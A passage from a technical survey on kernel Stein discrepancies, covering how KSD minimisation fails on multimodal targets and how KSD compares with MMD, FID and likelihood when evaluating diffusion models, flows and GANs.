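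*Low Stein Discrepancy via Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (2025) trains a neural network to produce points with a low KSD and compares their Stein discrepancy with that of points from SVGD and Stein Points. A method that minimises the KSD directly has an advantage in such a comparison, so its users should also check the errors in means, variances or other quantities of interest.

### A point in the valley

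The equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1) shows how minimising the KSD can mislead. Its score is zero at both peaks and also at the midpoint, where the density is lowest. For a single point the IMQ kernel gives

KSD² = s_p(x)² + 1,

so a point at −5, 0 or 5 has a KSD of 1. No other position does better, although the density at 0 is only about 0.000007 of the density at a peak.

With two points, the KSD can even favour the valley.

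| Sample | KSD |
|---|---|
| −5 and 5, one on each peak | 0.706 |
| 0 and 5, the valley and one peak | 0.702 |
| 4.46 and 5.54, both near one peak | 0.517 |

The Stein kernel is slightly lower between a point at 5 and a point in the valley than between a point at 5 and one on the other peak, because the part of the kernel that rewards separation is more negative at distance 5 than at distance 10. The best-scoring of the three samples leaves out half of the target.

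SVGD moves a single point in the direction of the score, which is about 24x near the midpoint at 0, so the point moves away from the valley. KSD descent instead moves a single point to reduce s_p(x)², which is zero at the midpoint, so any point that starts within about 0.46 of the midpoint ends there.

Adding more points does not always free points that are stuck. Take the same mixture in the plane, with modes at (−5, 0) and (5, 0). If every point starts on the vertical line halfway between the modes, KSD descent leaves them all on it, because by symmetry nothing pushes them left or right. The KSD does reveal this failure, since points that match the target perfectly along the line have a KSD of about 0.67 however many there are, compared with about 0.06 for a thousand perfect draws from the target. But a few stray points in the valley between the modes would barely raise the KSD of an otherwise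 good sample.

Korba and colleagues reported in 2021 that KSD descent can get stuck in such spurious local minima. Stein Points has the same weakness, because its optimiser searches the whole space. Gao and Arias-Castro note that the original Stein Points code picks the first point by minimising k_p(x, x), a rule that a valley point satisfies as well as a peak does. They do not recommend starting this way, and their own package begins near the highest peak.

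Thinning can select a point in the valley between the modes only if the sampler visited the valley. This is unlikely with modes at ±5, but with modes at ±3, about 90 of every 100,000 exact draws lie within 0.1 of the midpoint, where the density is about 2 percent of its peak.

### Penalties for valley points

Bénard and colleagues analysed these failures of Stein thinning in 2023 and proposed a regularised version that adds two terms to the selection rule. One is the sum of the positive second derivatives of log p along each coordinate. In the one-dimensional example, the second derivative is 24 at the midpoint and −1 at the peaks, so the first term of the selection rule rises from 1 to 25 at the midpoint and stays at 1 at the peaks.

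The other subtracts λ log p(x), which favours points of high density. An unknown normalising constant does not matter, because it changes every candidate's total by the same amount. In the example, the added term is 11.8λ larger at the valley point than at a point on a peak. This term can also improve the mode proportions, since it favours the taller mode.

Neither penalty fully solves the problem. Second derivatives can take a lot of computation, and the coordinate rule can miss a diagonal valley. For example, take an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians in 30 dimensions, with centres 5 units either side of the origin along the main diagonal. At the midpoint, the second derivative of the log density along every coordinate is 25/30 − 1, which is negative, so the penalty is zero. A large λ crowds the points towards the peaks and makes the sample too narrow. The taller mode also doesn't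 always hold more probability, because that depends on width as well as height.

After any of these algorithms has run, a user can check the output with little extra computation by comparing the log density of each chosen point with the values along an ordinary chain started in the nearest mode. In the example, a point midway between the two Gaussians would have a log density 11.8 below the peak, and draws from either Gaussian fall that far below its own peak only about once in a million times.

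## Evaluating trained generative models

A generative model learns a distribution from data, so evaluating it means comparing the model with observations as well as checking its sampler. The KSD's usefulness depends on access to the model's score. Energy-based models and normalising flows have exact scores, diffusion models have approximate ones, and many image generators provide only samples.

### Models with an exact score

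The score of an energy-based model is −∇E(x). A normalising flow passes simple noise through a chain of invertible layers, which gives it an exact, normalised density and therefore a score. In both cases the model is the target and real data are the samples. The data should be held out from training, because the model's parameters were fitted to the training data.

Schrab and colleagues applied KSDAgg, their multi-bandwidth test, to a normalising flow trained on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They tested real digits against the flow's density. KSDAgg had higher power than KSD tests with a single bandwidth, which was either set to the median distance between points or tuned on half of the data or on extra data. With 200 images, KSDAgg took 0.084 seconds, compared with 0.010 for the median test and 0.064 to 0.070 for the tuned ones.

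In this experiment, higher power means rejecting an imperfect flow more often, so the results compare the tests and do not measure how good the flow is. A test may also reject a flow simply because MNIST pixels take only 256 values, whereas the flow has a continuous density. Unless the user adds a little noise to the pixels, as is usual when training flows, a consistent test will reject even an excellent flow given enough samples.

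Users can also draw exact samples from a flow, which gives them a better way to set the threshold. They can generate many sets of n images, compute each set's KSD, and compare the real data's KSD with those values. Schrab and colleagues prove that this parametric bootstrap controls the false-alarm rate at every sample size, whereas the wild bootstrap, which uses random signs, does so only for large samples. Energy-based models usually lack a reliable sampler, so their users need the wild bootstrap.

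Bandwidth does not always matter. Liu and colleagues repeated the 2016 experiment on a restricted Boltzmann machine, this time with an IMQ kernel, and the test's power was almost the same for all three bandwidths they tried.

### Two comparisons for a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns a vector field s_θ(x, t) that approximates the score of the data after noise is added at level t. Comparing this field with generated samples tests the sampling procedure, because the samples should follow the distribution that the learned scores describe. Comparing it with real data noised to level t tests how well the model has learned the data.

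The two kinds of error can cancel. Suppose that the data follow N(0, 1) and the model has learned the score −x/0.8, which belongs to a normal distribution with variance 0.8. Sampling with the unadjusted Langevin algorithm at step size 0.64 raises this variance to exactly 1, so the generated samples have the same distribution as the data and no comparison between the two could reveal a fault. However, both samples have a KSD of about 0.09 against the learned score, using the same IMQ kernel as earlier. This is about twice the typical value for 1,000 exact draws from the learned distribution. Reducing the step size would bring the KSD of the generated samples close to zero but leave that of the real data at 0.09, so the user would know that the remaining error is in the model.

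A full diffusion sampler can produce samples with a high KSD even with infinitely small steps. It uses the learned scores at every noise level in turn, and if these are inconsistent with each other, the final samples may not match the score at the last level.

Comparing a trained model with real data by squared KSD gives a measure whose optimum is known to be zero, whereas the optimum of the training loss depends on the unknown data distribution. Training adds noise to a data point x₀ to get x = αx₀ + σε, where ε is standard normal, and fits s_θ to −ε/σ. The average of −ε/σ over all the x₀ and ε that could have produced x is the true score, but individual values scatter widely around it, so even a perfect model has a positive loss. If the data follow N(0, 1), α² + σ² = 1 and σ = 0.1, that loss is 99. A loss of 99.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the optimum. For the squared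 KSD, a bootstrap can show how far above zero the estimate from a given sample would typically fall for a perfect model. At noise levels where modes overlap, the KSD also responds to the modes' proportions.

### Scores that grow as the noise vanishes

A common approximation places natural images near a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space. As a diffusion model's noise level falls to zero, the density of the noised images becomes a thin layer around this surface, and the score, which points back towards it, grows without limit. Theoretical work on diffusion models therefore usually stops at a small positive noise level. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) does the same, and cites evidence that training can waste a network's capacity on the score's large components perpendicular to the surface.

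The KSD can be large even for perfect draws. Suppose that 784-pixel images vary with standard deviation 1 in 50 directions and have noise with standard deviation 0.01 in the other 734. The score component in each of those 734 directions is typically about 100 in magnitude, so ‖s_p(x)‖² averages about 7.3 million. With a wide kernel whose values are close to 1, 10,000 perfect draws have a KSD of about 27.

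A model error that shifts every image by half a standard deviation along the surface is substantial, but it gives a squared KSD of at most 0.25. Shifting every image by 0.001 perpendicular to the surface would be invisible, yet the squared KSD could be as high as 100. The U-statistic for 10,000 perfect draws has a standard deviation of about 38, so a test would probably detect the invisible error and miss the substantial one.

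More noise reverses this. If the user adds noise with standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, the U-statistic's standard deviation falls to about 0.015, while the squared KSD of the shift along the surface falls only to about 0.16. The test then easily detects the shift along the surface but misses the perpendicular one. Differences finer than the added noise also disappear, so reporting the KSD at several noise levels is better than choosing one.

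### Learned fields that are not gradients

The score of a distribution with density p is the gradient of log p. Most diffusion models use networks that output a vector at each point without requiring the vectors to form a gradient, and the learned field is generally not the gradient of any function. In that case no distribution has the field as its score, so no sample distribution has a KSD of exactly zero against it when the kernel is rich enough.

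Some errors of this kind are harmless. For example, the score of a two-dimensional standard normal target is −x, but a model might learn −x + Jx, where J rotates a vector by 90 degrees. The extra term pushes points around circles centred on the origin. The density is constant on each circle, so this motion leaves the distribution unchanged, and a Langevin sampler with tiny steps still produces perfect samples. But the KSD of these samples against the learned field is about 0.40, compared with 0.06 for 1,000 perfect draws against the true score.

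Khelifa and colleagues analyse this for diffusion models. At each noise level, they split the score error into a gradient part and a part that circulates without changing the density of the noisy data. If the whole error is of the second kind, the generated distribution is exactly right, however large the error. More generally, they prove that

KL(data ‖ generated) ≤ ½ ∫ σ_t² E‖gradient part of the error at level t‖² dt,

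where σ_t is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The usual bound has the full error in place of the gradient part. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a large total error does not by itself guarantee that the generated distribution is wrong by any particular amount.

The theory was tested on a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, for which the true KL divergence can be calculated. The new bound ranked the artificial score errors almost exactly as the true divergence did (rank correlation 0.99), while the old bound ranked them poorly. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gradient part of the error fell about a hundredfold during training. The circulating part rose early, then levelled off, and eventually made up nearly all of the remaining error.

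On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they correlated each error with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the most common measure of image quality. For the smallest network, the rank correlation was 0.97 for the gradient part and 0.76 for the full error. For the largest, it was 0.97 and 0.94, so the choice of error mattered most when the network was too small.

These results concern the continuous-time process. With finite steps, circulation can affect the samples. In the rotation example, a step size of 0.5 gives the samples a variance of 1.33 in each coordinate, compared with 1.14 without the rotation.

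For the KSD, the natural repair is to allow only gradients as test fields. If g = ∇φ, the Langevin operator with the learned score gives

Δφ(x) + ∇φ(x)·s_θ(x, t),

where Δφ is the sum of the second derivatives of φ. By Stein's identity, its average over the noisy data is the average of ∇φ·e, where e is the score error. The circulating part contributes nothing to this average, by definition. Khelifa and colleagues maximise a closely related quantity by training a second network to represent φ, which adds roughly 5 to 10 percent to the cost of training. A network of limited size underestimates the gradient error, so a low value may only mean that this second network is too weak.

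*Efficient Learning of Stationary Diffusions with Stein-type Discrepancies* (Bleile, Lumpp and Drton, 2026) studies the same choice when fitting random processes to data from systems with feedback, so that the long-run distribution of the process matches the data. An earlier loss by Lorch and colleagues uses gradient test fields and is insensitive to circulation. Bleile and colleagues instead use arbitrary vector fields, as in the ordinary KSD. Their loss takes much less computation because it needs fewer derivatives of the kernel. But it is zero only if the process is also reversible, meaning that it looks the same run forwards and backwards, so a circulating process with the right long-run distribution still has a positive loss.

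A model that computes an energy and differentiates it also avoids the problem, because its field is a gradient by construction. OuYang and colleagues point out other advantages of having the energy, including combining several models and correcting samples by reweighting.

### Generators that provide only samples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) transforms noise into images and gives neither a density nor a score. In 2022, Xu and Reinert, in *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models*, proposed estimating the Stein operator from generated samples. The generator can produce as many samples as the user wants, so a shortage of real data does not limit the estimate. The method has five steps:

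1. Generate N samples, each with m coordinates, and choose B coordinates at random with replacement.
2. For each chosen coordinate i, estimate the score of that coordinate given the others, sᵢ, by score matching. This is a one-dimensional score, but it depends on m − 1 other values. One version of the method summarises these by their mean.
3. Build the operator that maps a function g to the average of ∂g/∂xᵢ + g sᵢ over the chosen coordinates, and use it to compute a squared discrepancy for the n real observations in the same way as a V-statistic.
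4. Generate many new sets of n samples and compute the same statistic for each.
5. Reject the generator if the value for the real data exceeds the 95th percentile of the values for the generated sets.

The calibration in steps 4 and 5 keeps a poor estimate in step 2 from raising the false-alarm rate, because real and generated sets have the same distribution if the generator is perfect. A poor estimate does reduce power, but when Xu and Reinert used a deliberately wrong Gaussian estimate, their test remained competitive.

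The experiments covered several generators on MNIST, with 600 generated images and 100 real ones reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and on CIFAR-10, with 800 generated images and 200 real ones reduced to 8 × 8. They included MMDAgg, the MMD counterpart of KSDAgg, for comparison. DCGAN is a GAN built from convolutional layers, and NCSN is an early relative of diffusion models. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5 percent level. The rows for real images check for false alarms.

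| Images tested against the data | Stein test | Stein test with mean summary | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: simple GAN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST: DCGAN | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| MNIST: variational autoencoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| MNIST: NCSN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST: real images | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10: DCGAN | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10: NCSN | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
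| CIFAR-10: CIFAR-10.1, a later set of similar photographs | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10: real images | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The Stein tests rejected the generators at least as often as MMDAgg in every case. On CIFAR-10, all the tests rejected the real photographs in CIFAR-10.1 more often than the generated images, so the rejection rate reflects any difference from the reference data, not how realistic the images look. On MNIST, the mean-summary version rejected every generator every time, so it could not rank them.

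### What the estimated operator can hide

Xu and Reinert acknowledge that the summary in step 2 limits what the test can detect. For example, suppose a generator produces four standard normal pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 have correlation 0.4, as do pixels 3 and 4. Pixels 1 and 3 have correlation −0.4, as do pixels 2 and 4, and the other two pairs are uncorrelated. Each pixel is then uncorrelated with the mean of the other three, so its estimated score given that mean is −xᵢ, the same as for independent pixels. Real data with four independent pixels would match the estimated operator, and the test would have essentially no power to reject the generator.

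A second limitation, unrelated to the summary, is that the operator in step 3 applies a single function g to all coordinates and averages the results, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. For example, suppose the generator's pixels are independent standard normals, and in the real data the first pixel is 0.5 brighter on average and the second 0.5 darker. If both pixels have equal weight in the average, the discrepancy is zero even with exact scores. Choosing coordinates at random usually makes the weights unequal, which exposes this error, but each run still checks only one weighted combination of the score differences. Giving each coordinate its own test function, as the ordinary KSD does, would remove this weakness.

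The score estimate is also least reliable on data that the model does not cover, where the KSD is normally most useful. Score matching uses only the generator's samples, so if real images include a type that the generator never produces, the estimated score there is an extrapolation and could be small.

Reducing an image to 49 or 64 averages removes nearly all fine detail, so the tests above would miss a generator whose only fault was in texture.

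### What other metrics need and miss

The MMD compares generated with real samples. The FID does too, but first passes every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. It then compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

The kernel inception distance applies the MMD to features from the Inception network. Evaluating a model by likelihood means averaging log p over held-out data, which requires a normalised density. Flows and autoregressive models provide one, but for a diffusion model the calculation involves solving a differential equation for each image.

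A one-dimensional example shows how differently these measures respond. In the first, third and fourth cases, the data follow an equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1). In the second, the data follow N(5, 1) alone and the model is that mixture. The Fréchet distance uses x itself instead of Inception features. The likelihood row gives the shortfall from the best possible average log density. All values assume unlimited data.

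| Measure | Needs from the model | Model drops the left mode | Model adds a false mode | Model has 80/20 weights | Model is one normal with the data's mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSD, IMQ kernel | Score | 4.2 | Below 0.000005 | Below 0.000004 | 0.26 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 | Samples | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Fréchet distance | Samples | 41.8 | 41.8 | 9.95 | 0 |
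| Likelihood | Normalised density | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

The KSD misses the false mode and the wrong weights, for the reasons given earlier. The Fréchet distance misses the last error because it compares only means and covariances. The MMD detects all four errors, but only if the user can obtain good samples from the model, and its power may be low in pixel space.

The likelihood responds to every error, but in the last row its shortfall for the false mode is only 0.69, a difference that is easy to overlook in high dimension. Mixing a good image model with pure noise, so that 99 percent of the output is noise, lowers the log-likelihood of a real image by at most log 100 ≈ 4.6, often a tiny fraction of the total for an image with thousands of pixels. The KSD is even less sensitive to this failure, because the added noise hardly changes the score near real images. A person looking at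 the output would see the problem at once, and the FID would also detect it.

The KSD is best for testing whether a model's density has the right local shape around the data, while sample-based metrics are better for checking what the model generates. An evaluation of an energy-based model should include both if the user has a trustworthy sampler.

### Why image metrics use learned features

Pixel distances poorly reflect how similar two images look. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values without changing what a person sees. Distances between features from a trained network usually match visible similarity better, and a large photograph has fewer features than pixels.

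The KSD is hard to apply to these features because the model's score is a gradient with respect to pixels, while the density of a feature vector is an integral over every image that produces it. Even for a single linear feature u = a·x, where a has length one, the score at u is the average of a·s_p(x) over all images x with that value of u. Estimating this average requires samples from the model restricted to those images.

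Some diffusion models compress images with an autoencoder and learn the score of the compressed representation. A user can encode real images and compute the KSD there, but the result does not measure errors in the autoencoder. Alternatively, a user can keep the pixel score and choose a base kernel that compares features, k(φ(x), φ(y)), where φ is the feature network. The KSD formula still holds if φ is smooth enough, but the Stein kernel then contains derivatives of φ, and pixel scores that grow as the noise vanishes remain a problem. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (Eguchi, 2026) presents the KSD as a diagnostic for models with a known or approximated score and recommends computing it on low-dimensional features. This is easiest when the model itself works in those features.

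Recent papers on trained generative models mostly report measures other than the KSD. Khelifa and colleagues use the FID for image quality, and the papers on Boltzmann generators and mixture weights discussed earlier also use other measures. These papers suggest that the KSD is not a standard measure for such models, but they are too few and too varied to show how often the field reports it.

### Training with Stein discrepancies

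Stein discrepancies can also serve as training objectives. For an energy-based model with density proportional to exp(f_θ(x)), the gradient of the likelihood includes an average over the model's own samples, which are slow to produce. Minimising the KSD of the data against the model avoids this average. Liu and colleagues give the gradient of the squared KSD as twice the data average of ∇_θ∇ₓf_θ(x)·g_θ(x), where g_θ is the direction in which SVGD would move the data points towards the model. This gradient requires second derivatives of f_θ, whereas score matching requires third derivatives. Stein contrastive divergence approximates it with first derivatives, by moving each data point a short distance along g_θ and against it and comparing ∇_θ f_θ at the two positions. SteinGAN trains a generator to imitate SVGD steps towards the energy-based model, while the model learns to distinguish the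 generator's output from real data. After training on nearly 3 million photographs of bedrooms, it produced recognisable bedroom images. Fisher and colleagues (2021) trained a network to turn noise into samples from a Bayesian posterior by minimising the KSD, and in regular cases found the results no less accurate than those from minimising the KL divergence. After training with a Stein discrepancy, as after choosing points to minimise the KSD, the user needs to check the result with another measure.
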